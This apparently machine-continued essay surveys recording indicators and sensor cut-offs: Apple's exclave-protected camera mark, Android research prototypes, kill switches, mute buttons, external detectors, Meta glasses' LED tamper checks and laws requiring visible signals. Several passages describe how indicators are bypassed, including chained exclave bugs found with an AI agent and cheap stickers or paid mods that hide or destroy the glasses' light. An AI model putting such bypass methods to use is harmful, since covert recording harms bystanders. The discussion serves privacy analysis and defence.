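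A reader using the name ChooseLinux-instead raised an objection that Gruber's argument doesn't address, suggesting that Apple might have avoided a wired lamp so that it could still comply if a government demanded secret access to the camera. The comment lists several occasions on which Apple yielded to governments, but offers no evidence that this influenced the Neo's design. The technical point is still sound. Apple writes and signs the exclaves' software, so it could presumably change how the mark behaves, but it can't rewire a laptop it has already sold. A wired lamp therefore constrains its maker in a way that the Neo's mark doesn't, and a determined owner can open the case and trace the circuit.

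Exclaves have some advantages over wired lamps. Apple's approach can cover microphones, as Vesselin Bontchev, another commenter, noted, including those that listen all day for a wake phrase. An exclave can also withhold pictures if the indicator isn't working, whereas an ordinary wired lamp can burn out while the camera keeps running.

To solve the last problem, ChooseLinux-instead suggested using a small light sensor to monitor the lamp and powering the camera only once the sensor detects light. This would enforce, without software, Apple's rule that the camera can't take pictures unless the light is on. But a failed lamp would disable the camera, which the commenter admitted was "worryingly close to planned obsolescence".

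The purpose of the exclave design is to keep the indicator working even after the rest of the system is compromised. A commenter called Rontea defended Apple on different grounds, arguing that an attacker who can break in deeply enough to disable the indicator has already caused far bigger problems. That is true of the victim's files and passwords, but a camera can also show what is happening in a bedroom, which may never have been in any file, and a victim who sees the light can cover the lens.

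So Gruber's comparison is roughly right for a remote intruder who controls only the kernel. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to get from the kernel into the exclaves.

### Bugs inside the exclaves

In November 2026 Stefan Esser, a security researcher, announced a Black Hat Asia talk about attacking exclaves. His abstract, reproduced in *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026), says that a single bug in one exclave service gave his team a foothold on older devices. An AI agent then found more bugs until the team could run its own code in exclaves on the newest devices as well. The researchers combined the bugs to move from one exclave to another, with the indicator light as their goal.

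Esser names no models. Exclaves work only on chips from the M4 and A18 onwards, so his "older devices" probably date from 2024 or 2025, and the newest ones in November 2026 would presumably include the iPhone 18 Pro. He doesn't say in the abstract whether Apple has fixed the bugs or responded to them, or whether his team has filmed with the indicator off. He promises to explain what someone would need to "tinker with the indicator lights" on current Apple devices, which could mean a complete bypass or something less.

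The bugs Esser reports already damage the guarantee, because they concern the isolation on which everything else depends. Apple could reply that it promised protection against intruders with kernel privileges in macOS, and that an intruder inside an exclave has gone beyond those privileges. Esser doesn't specify what access an intruder needs to begin with. But if kernel privileges are enough to exploit the bugs, as seems likely, the distinction would give users little comfort, because an intruder who controlled the kernel would soon control the exclaves too.

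The first bug was in an exclave service, where readers who worried about complexity had expected a weakness. The microkernel's proof doesn't cover such programs. The service may have had nothing to do with cameras, since the team could move from one exclave to the next. An indicator's trusted computing base can therefore include exclaves that don't help draw it.

The attack is probably still difficult. An intruder would have to break into the device, take over the kernel and then chain together several more bugs, each of which Apple can fix with an update. The laptop owner in the first section thought there was a 1 in 100 chance of a secret recording. Suppose one in ten of the intruders capable of such a recording could also get through the exclaves and hide the mark. If the mark always appears for the other nine, seeing no mark would lower the owner's estimate to about 1 in 1,000. On a device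 whose kernel controls the mark, all of those intruders could hide it, so seeing no mark would leave the estimate at 1 in 100.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the share could be much higher for a journalist targeted by a well-funded spyware customer. It may also rise for everyone as AI agents make such bugs easier to find. Apple can use the same kind of agent to find them first, but it has to fix every route to the indicator, while an intruder needs only one. By contrast, no software bug would let an intruder switch off a lamp wired to the sensor's power.

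### Research prototypes on Android phones

University researchers tried to protect sensors from a compromised operating system years before Apple's exclaves appeared. Some used TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the chip between a normal world, which runs the phone's usual software, and a secure world. The secure world can reserve memory and devices, and the normal world's kernel can't reclaim them. Others used virtualization, in which software called a hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and can block its actions.

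*Viola* (Mirzamohammadi and Amiri Sani, 2016) addresses trustworthy indicators most directly. Its monitor enforces a rule linking a sensor to a signal by checking the instructions that software sends to the hardware and blocking any that would break the rule. The project's page at UC Irvine describes two versions for phones. On a Galaxy Nexus, a light blinks when the microphone is in use, and on a Nexus 5, the phone vibrates when the camera is in use. Vibration can alert an owner whose phone is in a pocket when an intruder turns on the camera, but it doesn't alert bystanders.

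Viola's monitor is designed to run in either the kernel or a hypervisor, but only in the hypervisor could it withstand an intruder who controls the kernel. The researchers also published a proof to accompany the monitor's checks. Like Apple's proof for its microkernel, it makes one small part of the system more reliable, but the user still has to trust whatever is underneath that part.

*Ditio* (Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) records when a phone's sensors are active, so that an auditor can later check whether the phone followed a given policy. It combines virtualization with TrustZone to protect the log, connects to a trusted server to establish each logging session, and includes a formally verified tool for analysing the results. Ditio doesn't warn the person near the phone, but it would suit an overseer who arrives after the event. In Lower Merion, investigators could have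 used a log like this to determine exactly when each laptop's camera had been running.

In tests on a development board and a Nexus 5, Ditio slowed the camera and microphone negligibly, but heavy use of the Nexus 5's camera consumed up to 17 percent more power. That increase, which might make a phone maker hesitate, comes from a research prototype on a phone that wasn't designed for it, whereas Apple could build the protection into its chips.

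The third project, *SeCloak* (Lentz, Sen and colleagues, 2018), has no recording indicator. It uses TrustZone to let people turn off a phone's cameras, microphones and radios and be sure they stay off, even if an intruder has taken over the phone's main software. The researchers had in mind journalists who need to turn off their radios to protect a source, and people who want no camera or microphone running during a private meeting.

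This guarantee is easier to keep than Apple's. The user decides in advance to turn the camera off, and the secure world enforces that decision. SeCloak therefore doesn't need rules for which camera uses deserve a signal, a mark that is visible on a crowded screen, or a user who is looking at it. However, legitimate programs can't use the camera either, and the user still has to trust the code in the secure world.

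## Switches and covers that cut the sensor off

Tape over a camera's lens does much the same job as SeCloak, without software. Both prevent capture, whereas an indicator only reports it. A kill switch, a physical control that cuts a sensor's power or signal, also prevents capture.

Covering the lens matters most when an intruder can switch off the indicator light. The intruder can still run the camera, but the pictures will show only the tape over the lens. The tape also works when nobody is watching the light.

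### What four designs cut

A lens cover blocks only light, so the camera can keep running behind it and the microphone still works. Anyone can see whether the cover is closed, and no remote intruder can slide it open.

A power switch disconnects the sensor from its power supply. Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues (2022) report in *TickTock* that Purism, which sells privacy-focused computers, builds laptops with a switch that can cut the microphone's power. Phones can have the same kind of switch. The owner can see the switch's position but not the wiring, and a switch that only sent a request to the operating system would look the same. Ramesh and colleagues therefore object that owners still have to trust the manufacturer.

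Apple's laptops disconnect the microphone when the lid closes. *Hardware microphone disconnect* explains that a sensor detects the closed lid, for instance from the hinge angle, and signals a simple circuit that nobody can reprogram. Within about half a second, the circuit cuts either the line that carries sound data to the main chip or a line the microphone needs to work. Apple designed this to prevent any software, including firmware, from using the microphone while the lid is closed. It left the camera connected because a closed lid already blocks the view. iPads from 2020 onwards have a similar disconnect, which works when the owner closes a compatible case.

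Apple has narrowed its description of this feature. In October 2018 it said that every laptop with its T2 security chip had a disconnect "implemented in hardware alone" (quoted in MacRumors, 2018). Among laptops with that chip, the current description applies the phrase only to the 13-inch MacBook Pro, the MacBook Air and models from 2019 or later. Owners of larger 2018 models couldn't have discovered the difference by closing the lid.

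Amazon's Echo smart speakers have a button that turns off the microphones and lights a red lamp. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) explains that the circuit can power the lamp or the microphones, but never both. Neither software nor a voice command can turn the microphones back on, and they stay off if someone unplugs the speaker and plugs it in again.

The Echo's microphone-off light is a hardware interlock, but unlike most indicators it is lit when the sensor is off. If it burns out, the owner wrongly believes that the microphones are on, which does little harm, whereas a burnt-out camera light can let the camera record without anyone noticing. The Echo also has a blue light that shows when it is sending sound to Amazon's servers, but Amazon doesn't describe a similar interlock for it.

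An owner can't tell from the red lamp whether the microphones have lost power. The blog electronupdate took apart an Echo Flex to find out. According to Hackaday (2021), the parts were tiny and confusingly marked, so the blog opened some of the chips to examine the silicon. It concluded that the button appears to be "very real and functional", as reposted in Wearable Reviews' *Is the Amazon Echo Flex mute button real or fake?* (2021). This is good evidence about one model, but few owners could repeat the test.

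| Design | What it cuts | What can still work | What a person can check by looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens cover | Light reaching the camera | Camera electronics and microphone | Whether the lens is covered |
| Power switch | The sensor's power | Any sensor without a switch | The switch's position, but not the wiring |
| Apple's lid disconnect | The microphone's data line or an input it needs | The camera, behind a closed lid | Whether the lid is closed, but not the circuit |
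| Echo mute button | Power to the microphones | The speaker's other functions | The red lamp, but not the circuit |

### Forgotten covers and distrusted buttons

Covers work only if people remember to close them. In *Smart Webcam Cover*, Do, Park and colleagues (2021) surveyed 200 people in the United States who cover their laptop cameras, and 61.5 percent could recall a recent occasion when they had forgotten to close the cover and would have wanted it closed. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened because they expected people to estimate it badly.

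The team then built a cover that closes automatically. It has a film that stays opaque unless a current makes it clear, and a sensor that detects whether the laptop's camera light is on. When the light goes off, the film turns opaque. An intruder who records with the light off, as Brocker and Checkoway did, would therefore capture almost nothing.

In the first version, the film also cleared automatically when the light came on. One interviewee pointed out that an intruder could open the cover by turning on the light, so the team added a button that the owner has to press. The design doesn't stop an intruder from watching during the owner's video calls, when the film is clear. Even when opaque, the film lets through enough light to show whether a room is bright or dark, and another interviewee worried that a hacker might use this to work out whether anyone was home.

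In the final evaluation, 20 people watched videos of the automatic cover and an ordinary one, then rated on a five-point scale whether each would always cover the camera when they wanted it to. The median rating was 5 for the automatic cover and 3 for the ordinary one. Both had a median of 4 for covering the lens completely. All the participants had previously forgotten to close a cover, so they had more reason than most to like one that closes itself. They expected the automatic cover to work, but they never used it, and a trial in people's homes would be needed to show whether it prevents such lapses.

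Microphones are harder to cover because sound passes through many materials. *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) reports on interviews with 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users, and a diary study of the users. *Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) cites it among the evidence that people distrust mute buttons and sometimes unplug their speakers instead. Unplugging works, but the owner has to wait for the speaker to restart after plugging it back in.

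Candid Mic is a battery-free microphone in a clamshell case. Light-sensitive cells in the base power the microphone in the lid through wires that meet at the hinge. When the owner closes the case, the cells get no light and the wires visibly separate. A small display turns green when the case is open and magenta when it is closed.

Sixteen people with privacy concerns about smart speakers tried Candid Mic and an Amazon Echo Dot. They rated how confident they were that each microphone, when muted, couldn't hear them. The median was 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo Dot, and 14 of the 16 gave Candid Mic the higher rating. They were slightly less confident that it would hear them when they wanted it to.

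But the researchers had staged the demonstration. The working prototype needed such a precise set-up that people couldn't handle it freely, so a hidden microphone picked up their commands and a researcher behind a one-way mirror passed them to Alexa. The researcher stopped when a participant closed the case. A hidden battery powered the display. Participants were very confident in the visible disconnection even though the hidden microphone was still in the room. They were much less confident in a button that, according to Amazon, does cut the power.

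The researchers acknowledge that they didn't tell participants about the Echo's internal switch, which may have lowered its rating. The experiment is good evidence that a visible gap in a circuit persuades people, but it doesn't show that they can tell whether a device is listening. One participant said that the separated wires could be a deception, which was a reasonable suspicion in that setting.

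Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, draw three design principles from this work and from a contactless tag that works only while its owner presses it:

- People should control the sensor directly, through a physical action they understand.
- They should be able to perceive whether it is on, and the device's construction should guarantee that what they perceive is true.
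- The sensor should turn on only when they deliberately activate it, and turn off by itself when they finish.

Someone has to close the case to turn Candid Mic off. Apple's lid disconnect requires no extra step because people close their laptops anyway, but they can't perceive whether it has worked.

For webcams and smart speakers, the paper assumes an adversary who works remotely and has no physical access to the device. These adversaries include manufacturers, which it treats as "honest but curious", meaning they obey the law but want people's data. This is generous, because a manufacturer has complete physical access before the sale. Do and colleagues concede that a dishonest maker could hide a component that stores enough energy to keep a device like Candid Mic running after its power supply disconnects. They call controls that look protective but offer little protection "privacy theater".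 As one remedy, they suggest that separate companies make the speaker and the microphone, so that the microphone's maker has less reason to want the recordings.

### A second device that watches the first

Someone who distrusts a laptop's manufacturer can also use a device made by someone else, such as TickTock, which Ramesh and colleagues built to detect from outside the case whether a laptop's microphone is on. Many laptop microphones digitize sound themselves and need a steady electrical pulse, called a clock signal, to time the conversion. Laptops normally supply this signal only while the microphone is recording. Some of it leaks from the cables and connectors as a weak electromagnetic signal, which a probe on the case can pick up.

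The microphone can't record without the clock, so even an intruder who controls the kernel shouldn't be able to record without producing the signal. The researchers assume, however, that the intruder has no physical access to the laptop and so can't plant a separate microphone in it.

TickTock found the signal on 27 of 30 laptops. On those 27, it recognised an active microphone in 99.6 percent of readings and gave no false alarms. All three failures were MacBooks, and the researchers couldn't detect the signal consistently on ten more. They suspect the aluminium case and short cables weaken the signal. MacBook owners therefore couldn't use TickTock to check Apple's lid disconnect.

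A more serious weakness was false alarms during ordinary use. On 20 of the 27 laptops, playing sound through the speakers started the same clock, so TickTock reported that the microphone was on when it wasn't. Anyone who often played music would soon learn to ignore the warning. TickTock did better on the six laptops released in 2019 or later, where it was correct 83.4 percent of the time on average during playback. On two laptops, an old version of the Linux-based system Ubuntu caused a similar problem by keeping the clock running all the time.

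TickTock worked on only 21 of 40 other devices, which included phones, tablets and smart speakers. Smart speakers are always plugged in, so they have little need to save power, and four of the eight tested kept the clock running even when they weren't recording. The prototype is also a stack of equipment that sits beside the laptop, and somebody has to find the right frequency and probe position for each model. The researchers hope to shrink it to the size of a USB stick.

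*Against the Law* (2016) proposes connecting a second device directly to a phone, to protect journalists whose phones might reveal their location even in airplane mode. The paper is by Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, and Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who exposed US surveillance programmes. They call airplane mode a "soft switch" because malware can turn on a radio without changing what the screen shows.

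Their "introspection engine" would look like a battery case for an iPhone 6 but have its own processor and screen. Wires connected to the phone's circuit board would monitor signals associated with its radios. If a radio became active when the journalist expected it to be off, the case would sound an alarm.

Huang and Snowden considered a simpler detector outside the phone that would pick up its radio transmissions. They rejected it because malware could record the phone's position without transmitting, then send that position when the journalist next turned on the radios. Nearby phone masts could also cause false alarms.

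Huang and Snowden took premise 5 unusually seriously. They wanted anyone to be able to inspect the design, and they included a test that a journalist could perform in the field. In a safe place, the journalist would briefly turn off airplane mode and check that the case detected each radio. If it missed one, the monitoring had failed. They also wanted the engine to keep working if a government got Apple's help to send the phone an update designed to evade the engine.

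A trained technician would have to open and modify each phone, so the journalist would need to trust the technician. The engine would also monitor only the radios, not the microphone or camera. According to Hackett (2016), the engine was still an experiment in July 2016, and its designers hoped to build and test a prototype over the next year. A follow-up paper, excerpted by Boing Boing (2017), set modest goals for a proof of concept, which would count and log signals using simple hardware and code that others could easily check.

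### What a switch leaves running

Huang and Snowden also tested disconnecting an antenna, which weakened the phone's Wi-Fi radio but did not disable it. The radio could still detect base stations in the same room, which might reveal the journalist's location.

When one sensor is cut off, others may still pick up related information. Mites, a sensor board for smart buildings described by Do and colleagues, measures vibration, motion, temperature and light as well as sound. If someone switched off only its microphone, the other sensors might still show that people were in the room. A separate switch for each sensor would give people more control, but they would have to understand what each sensor could reveal.

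People can still give Alexa voice commands through the Alexa app and a voice remote when an Echo is muted, according to Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device’s Microphones On or Off*. Both use separate microphones, which the mute button on the speaker doesn't disconnect. The button also can't recall anything the speaker has already sent. Protecting captured data requires other measures, such as cutting a network connection.

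### Assistants that have to keep sensing

A switch that protects people by cutting off a device's sensors also disables the functions that depend on them, which for a robot can be most of what it does. A muted Echo can't hear its wake word, so nobody can wake it by voice. Amazon says its household robot, Astro, can neither move nor respond to its wake word when its cameras, microphones and navigation sensors are off.

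Accessories don't remove this conflict. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2021) describes a trial of two smart speaker add-ons in 24 households. One blocked recording at the microphones, and the other cut the speaker's power. The researchers found trade-offs between usefulness, privacy and convenience. Candid Mic has the same problem, because people have to open it by hand and so lose the main convenience of a voice assistant.

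A sensor that can't be left off may need isolation instead of a switch or cover. *Hey Kimya, Is My Smart Speaker Spying on Me?* (2023) proposes a system for devices that wait for a particular event, such as a wake word. De Vaere and Perrig tested it with a wake-word detector on a small processor and found that it added little overhead and needed no hardware changes. But as with Apple's exclaves, the owner can't confirm the protection by looking at the device.

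Isolation also helps less when an assistant has to send much of what it hears to remote servers. An expert interviewed in *How Alexa is listening*, from Washington University in St. Louis, explains that Alexa now uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Echo speakers can't run large models themselves, so Amazon wants to process the recordings on its servers. Isolation can protect the sound that comes before a request, but not the request once it has left the house.

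Deciding when to turn the sensors off is harder with Meta's "super sensing" prototype glasses, because an assistant that helps people remember their day has no record of the hours when its sensors were off. Owners would have a reason to leave it on and use the switch only when they expected something private. But people often can't predict when a conversation will become private, and the assistant may already have recorded the private part by the time someone reaches for the switch.

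A visitor has even less control, because they can ask the owner to mute a speaker or take off a pair of glasses, but the owner decides whether to do it. Do and colleagues restrict their principles to devices that people own and operate, and they cite research in which owners treated other people's privacy as a secondary concern.

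## Smart glasses whose owners remove the light

The white recording light on Meta's smart glasses is meant to alert people nearby, such as strangers on a train, who may not know that the glasses have a camera. A visitor who knows about the camera can ask a host to take the glasses off, but a stranger may depend on the light. Some owners would rather keep it off, and they can work on the glasses for as long as they like. Most of the attacks on premise 2 described so far, in which someone suppresses the signal, came from remote intruders. Here the attacker is the owner, whose recording the light is meant to reveal.

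### Three kinds of protection against tampering

Engineers distinguish three ways of protecting an object from people who can get their hands on it:

- A tamper-resistant object is hard to alter. A safe with thick steel walls is tamper-resistant because a burglar needs time and heavy tools to get through them.
- A tamper-evident object shows afterwards that someone has altered it. The foil seal under a medicine bottle's cap won't stop anyone, but the next person to open the bottle can see that it is broken.
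- A tamper-responsive object detects an attempt to alter it and reacts, usually by shutting down or by ruining whatever it protects. Some of the boxes in which security guards carry cash stain the banknotes with ink if a thief forces them open.

Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the object later and cares about the result. A stranger on a train can't inspect another passenger's glasses and wouldn't know what an untouched pair looked like. Tamper resistance is difficult to build into a frame that must be light enough to wear all day. Meta has relied mainly on tamper response, so its glasses check the indicator light and block the camera if they detect a problem.

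### The light and the services that removed it

Meta's smart glasses have had a recording light since the first model, the Ray-Ban Stories of 2021. Meta (2026) says that the light has no off switch, blinks briefly for a photograph and keeps blinking throughout a video. The company tested how bright the light had to be for people to see it in daylight. According to UploadVR's *Meta Is Improving Its Smart Glasses Privacy LED Tampering Detection*, the light also pulses when wearers livestream, share their view on a video call, or use Live AI, which gives Meta's assistant the camera's view.

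The company added a light sensor to the next model, the first sold under the name Ray-Ban Meta. If the glasses detected that something was covering the indicator light, they took no photographs or video until the wearer uncovered it, so a wearer could no longer film in secret by taping over the light.

The check could detect a covered light but not a disabled one. In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who disabled the light for a small fee and had a growing list of customers around the United States. The altered glasses looked new and recorded as usual, but the light could no longer come on. Any owner could have this done, but it permanently altered the hardware.

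Meta responded that covering, disabling or otherwise tampering with the light violated its terms of service, Gizmodo reported. Meta also listed tamper detection among its improvements to bystanders' privacy, although the hobbyist had just bypassed it. By June 2026 many people were offering to destroy the light for $50 to $100, according to Android Authority's *Modders are turning Ray-Ban Meta glasses into spy gear* (2026).

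### The updates of July and August 2026

On 7 July 2026, Meta announced that its glasses would also disable the camera if they detected that someone had physically tampered with or destroyed the light (PPC Land, 2026). "No other kind of camera has done this," the company wrote. The update was mandatory and covered the Ray-Ban Meta, Oakley Meta and new $300 Meta Glasses lines, according to Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update*. Glasses with a disabled camera still work in other ways, but losing the camera matters more on glasses without a display.

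Meta also removes advertisements, posts and Marketplace listings for tampering services, may ban the accounts behind them, and takes legal action against sellers on and off its platforms. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a lawyer, Mark McCreary, who welcomed the new safeguard but thought it was at odds with the reported "super sensing" prototype.

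The July update didn't stop people from hiding a light that still worked. For Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature*, published at the end of that month, a reporter tested cheap accessories sold for this purpose, which any owner could use without modifying the glasses. With one fitted, some light was visible up close or at an angle, but the average person would not have noticed it, and outdoors the reporter couldn't see it at all. The light was undamaged, so the new check had nothing to detect. The older check for a covered light also failed, and the glasses never warned that anything was blocking it.

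Meta told Engadget that it was "exploring ways to strengthen our ability to detect such tampering". The reporter pointed out that Meta can recognise images from glasses with a broken light, but has more trouble tracing wearers whose light is intact.

Another weakness was that the glasses checked for a covered light only when a recording began, so a wearer could start filming and then cover it. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) compared this to the first PlayStation, which checked that a game disc was genuine only at start-up, so owners could then swap in a copy. On 27 August Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables division, announced that the camera would now stop if someone covered the light during a recording.

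*Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check* (Kuo, 2026) describes the change as a move from a precondition to an invariant. Before August, the light had to be uncovered when recording began, and now it has to stay uncovered for the whole recording. The glasses therefore have to keep checking, which uses battery power, and the interval between checks determines how much the camera can capture after the light is covered. Kuo notes that Meta has not published the interval or the detection method, or said whether all three product lines behave the same way. Without those details, outsiders have to test the glasses to find out how well the check works.

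An independent test in September found that the glasses could no longer record with the light covered at any point, according to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*, although a German data protection authority complained that the light was hard to see anyway. The test is good evidence that Meta fixed the timing problem, but weaker evidence about accessories that the glasses don't recognise as a cover. In mid-October, Ambrose (2026) still described a black market in such accessories in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington.

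### When the adversary owns the device

An owner who wants to remove the light has an easier task than someone attacking a laptop remotely, who has to find a way in and may lose access at any moment. The owner can open the frame, ruin one pair while practising and buy another, and nobody else learns about the failed attempts. Once one owner has found a method, others can buy it as a service or an accessory without needing any skill.

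The best defences against remote intruders do much less against owners. If a manufacturer wires a light to the camera's power line, malicious software can't film with the light off, but an owner who destroys the light may still have a working camera. An isolated processor can ensure that the command to turn on the light is sent, but that alone doesn't let it detect whether other people can see the light.

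Altered glasses also expose bystanders rather than their owner, who may have paid for the alteration. Laptop owners, by contrast, want a faulty camera light repaired because they are the people it leaves exposed. A bystander sees the glasses for a few seconds, can't test them and may never learn that a recording exists. Meta can therefore expect few complaints from victims that identify a particular pair, and has to detect most tampering itself. It also has less money directly at stake than a console maker, which loses sales when owners copy games. If an owner secretly films a stranger, Meta mainly risks its reputation.

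Kuo argues that anyone prepared to modify a device can defeat a check that the device performs on itself, and adds that all of Meta's checks run on the same chip as the camera. The claim about the chip must be partly inference, since Meta hasn't published its detection method, but Kuo's general argument doesn't depend on it.

As an alternative, Kuo describes an Apple patent application published on 13 August 2026. A protected audio processor would play a sound to signal that the device was capturing, and a separate protected microphone would confirm that the sound had played. The design would keep apps and malware away from this check, but the wearer would still have physical access to the speaker and the microphone, so Kuo goes too far in believing that the check would not depend on the wearer's good faith. The design's advantage is that the microphone would detect the signal itself, whereas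 Meta's original check only detected something covering the light. The sound would also have to be loud enough for bystanders to hear. The patent application doesn't commit Apple to making anything.

### What disabling the camera adds

Before Meta's mandatory update in July 2026, glasses whose light had been destroyed could still film without warning. The update should stop them from filming at all, including glasses that people had paid to have altered months earlier. Sellers of these alterations can no longer promise a lasting result, since Meta's next update may undo their work.

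Meta says that several tampering businesses have shut down, according to Android Central's *Meta just closed another loophole*. Himel also wrote that only "a tiny minority" of people try to get round the protections, and that the trouble this takes shows Meta's efforts are working. He gave no figure for the minority. Kuo replies that fitting a cheap accessory is much less trouble than destroying a component.

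Even if Himel is right about the numbers, the minority matters more than its size suggests. Suppose a bystander passes 1,000 wearers, 20 of whom are filming, and one of those 20 has hidden the light. If a wearer's light appears to be off, the chance that they are filming drops from 20 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,000. But the one who hid the light has gone to some trouble to film secretly, and is probably the one the bystander would most want to know about.

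The tamper response can also harm honest owners. The glasses may not be able to distinguish a light that broke in a fall from one that somebody destroyed, and Engadget describes the shutdown for a broken light as permanent.

The July update doesn't cover all of Meta's glasses. The Ray-Ban Stories have no light sensor, as UploadVR notes, so they can't perform even the original check for a covered light. Accounts differ on whether the update covers the first Ray-Ban Meta model. Road to VR reports that it covered all Ray-Ban Meta glasses, while Kuo lists only the second generation. The confusion may have arisen because Meta calls the first Ray-Ban Meta model part of its "second generation of glasses", counting the Stories as the first.

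Meta's update can't affect other companies' glasses either. It also doesn't affect phones and action cameras, which, as Meta points out, don't have such a light. Someone determined to film strangers in secret could also buy a camera made for concealment.

### Laws that require a visible signal

Meta chose to put a light on its glasses. Android Authority noted in June 2026 that no national law in the United States requires one on wearable recording devices. A manufacturer could therefore leave the light off its next model.

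Pennsylvania House Bill 2603, introduced on 5 June 2026 by state representative Joe Ciresi, would add rules for wearable recording devices to the state's wiretapping law. It defines an indicator as a light or device "that indicates that the device is capturing sound or video" (quoted in Littlechild, 2026, *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light*). The bill would ban making or selling such a wearable in Pennsylvania without an indicator, and would also ban using a second device to stop the indicator from working. Retailers would have to give buyers a separate document explaining the rules on consent and indicators. The few exceptions include police officers conducting a lawful criminal investigation.

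BGR's *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses* reports that the bill covers any wearable device that can record or transmit data. The bill also requires a signal for sound recording. Meta describes its light as a signal for photographs and video, so glasses that recorded only sound might need another indicator to comply.

Reports differ on when the bill would let wearers record other people. According to Littlechild, it would forbid recording anyone without their specific permission. Tech Newsday's *Pennsylvania bill would require smart glasses to display recording indicators* (2026) describes a ban only on recording people without their knowledge when the indicator is missing or disabled. If Tech Newsday's account is correct, the new ban would not prohibit a wearer with a working light from filming a stranger who hadn't noticed the light.

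Ciresi wants to prevent wearers from disabling the indicator but says the bill would not make smart glasses a liability risk, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*. The quoted definition sets no minimum brightness and doesn't require the light to resist tampering. Protection against tampering would then depend largely on the ban on disabling the light, which police could enforce only if they came across an altered pair.

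The House referred the bill on 5 June to its Communications and Technology Committee, which Ciresi chairs. As of mid-June, FastDemocracy's *HB 2603* (2026) showed no votes and no later action, and the bill still had to pass both chambers.

German law prohibits the sale of communication devices designed to film people without their noticing. The country's network regulator considers smart glasses legal "as long as the recording function is clearly visible", according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot. On that interpretation, a company that made its glasses without a light would risk losing the right to sell them in Germany.

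In August 2026 HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, filed a criminal complaint under this law. It named Meta's management, several retailers, and units of the spectacles maker EssilorLuxottica, including Ray-Ban. Prosecutors began a preliminary review. If they adopt the regulator's test, they will have to decide how visible a light must be. They may also have to decide how far a manufacturer is responsible if owners can easily hide a light that was visible when the glasses were sold.

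CNIL (2026), France's data protection authority, made smart glasses a priority of its presidency of the G7 privacy authorities' roundtable. In June it wrote that notification devices "have only a limited range and therefore appear insufficient", as quoted in TNW's *Meta's glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED*. It added that wearers must respect other people's privacy, which can mean asking permission before filming them. TNW summarises the European objection as "a light is not consent". Even a light that nobody could disable would not meet this objection, because people could see that they were being filmed without having agreed to it.

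Some institutions have stopped relying on the light. New York's court system banned glasses with cameras from more than 1,240 courthouses in July 2026, and Philadelphia's courts followed, Kuo reports. A guard enforcing such a ban has to recognise the glasses but not judge whether their light works. The ban also affects people with good reasons to wear them. Road to VR notes that the ban covers glasses with prescription lenses, and some blind people use smart glasses to identify objects and avoid hazards.

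Ambrose argues that new rules aimed at smart glasses are premature. All 50 states already have laws on recording conversations, many of them from the 1960s, and people once criticised smartphones and earlier cameras on similar grounds. A malicious person could just as easily livestream from a phone, which has no warning light. Ambrose proposes treating accessories that hide the light like signal jammers, which federal law bans, and licence-plate covers designed to defeat toll cameras, which many states ban.

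These comparisons support a new rule better than they support relying on old ones. Legislators had to pass bans aimed at license plate covers, and the plates were already compulsory. If legislators banned accessories that hide a recording light but didn't require the light, manufacturers could still leave it out. Ambrose's proposal resembles Ciresi's bill in forbidding people to defeat the indicator, but it doesn't make the indicator compulsory.

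The other arguments are also weaker than they look. Laws on recording conversations may not apply to a silent video of a stranger. Phones have no recording light, but people can usually see someone holding one up. A person wearing smart glasses may look the same whether or not they are filming.

### The shutter sound on phones

Phones in Japan and South Korea have had a compulsory camera sound for more than twenty years, though industry introduced it rather than parliament. Soon after the first camera phones appeared, Japanese phone companies and manufacturers adopted a shutter sound that owners couldn't mute, in response to worries about people secretly photographing women. In South Korea, the Telecommunications Technology Association, an industry standards body, set a standard in 2004 that requires phones to make a sound when they take a picture, even in silent mode.

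Unlike a light, a sound can reach people who are facing the other way. But the effect of the camera phone sound on secret photography is hard to measure. The industry introduced it when camera phones were still new, so there is little earlier experience to compare it with, and nobody can count the pictures that people decided not to take.

The phone standard clearly didn't end secret filming. The sound came from the phone's own camera app, and owners could install other apps that took pictures silently. People could also use small hidden cameras, which the standard didn't cover. In 2018, fourteen years after the standard came in, tens of thousands of women protested in Seoul against secret filming.

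Ordinary phone owners put up with the shutter sound whenever they photographed a sleeping baby or a page in a library. In a 2023 survey by South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, about 85 percent of respondents wanted to be able to turn it off.

Meta's glasses also make a shutter sound, but only the wearer can hear it. Meta says it is "simply not practical" to make the sound audible at a distance. It doesn't explain why, and phones have done this for years with small speakers. The speakers in glasses are meant for the wearer's ears, which may be part of the reason. Video would be harder than photographs, because the sound would have to continue or repeat to warn people who arrived after recording began.

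## Whether people notice and understand the signal

Suppose that no owner could disable the light on Meta's glasses. The light would still help a stranger on a train only if four things happened:

1. It was in the stranger's view.
2. The stranger noticed it.
3. The stranger understood that the glasses were recording.
4. The stranger could do something about it, such as moving away or objecting.

Premise 3, that someone notices the signal and understands it, covers the first three steps, and the fourth determines how useful that is. In Lower Merion, pupils saw the green light but got no further than the second step. Apple's display exclave handles the first step by checking that the mark on an iPhone is bright and unobscured, but it does not affect whether the owner looks at the mark or knows what it means.

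### A webcam light in the laboratory

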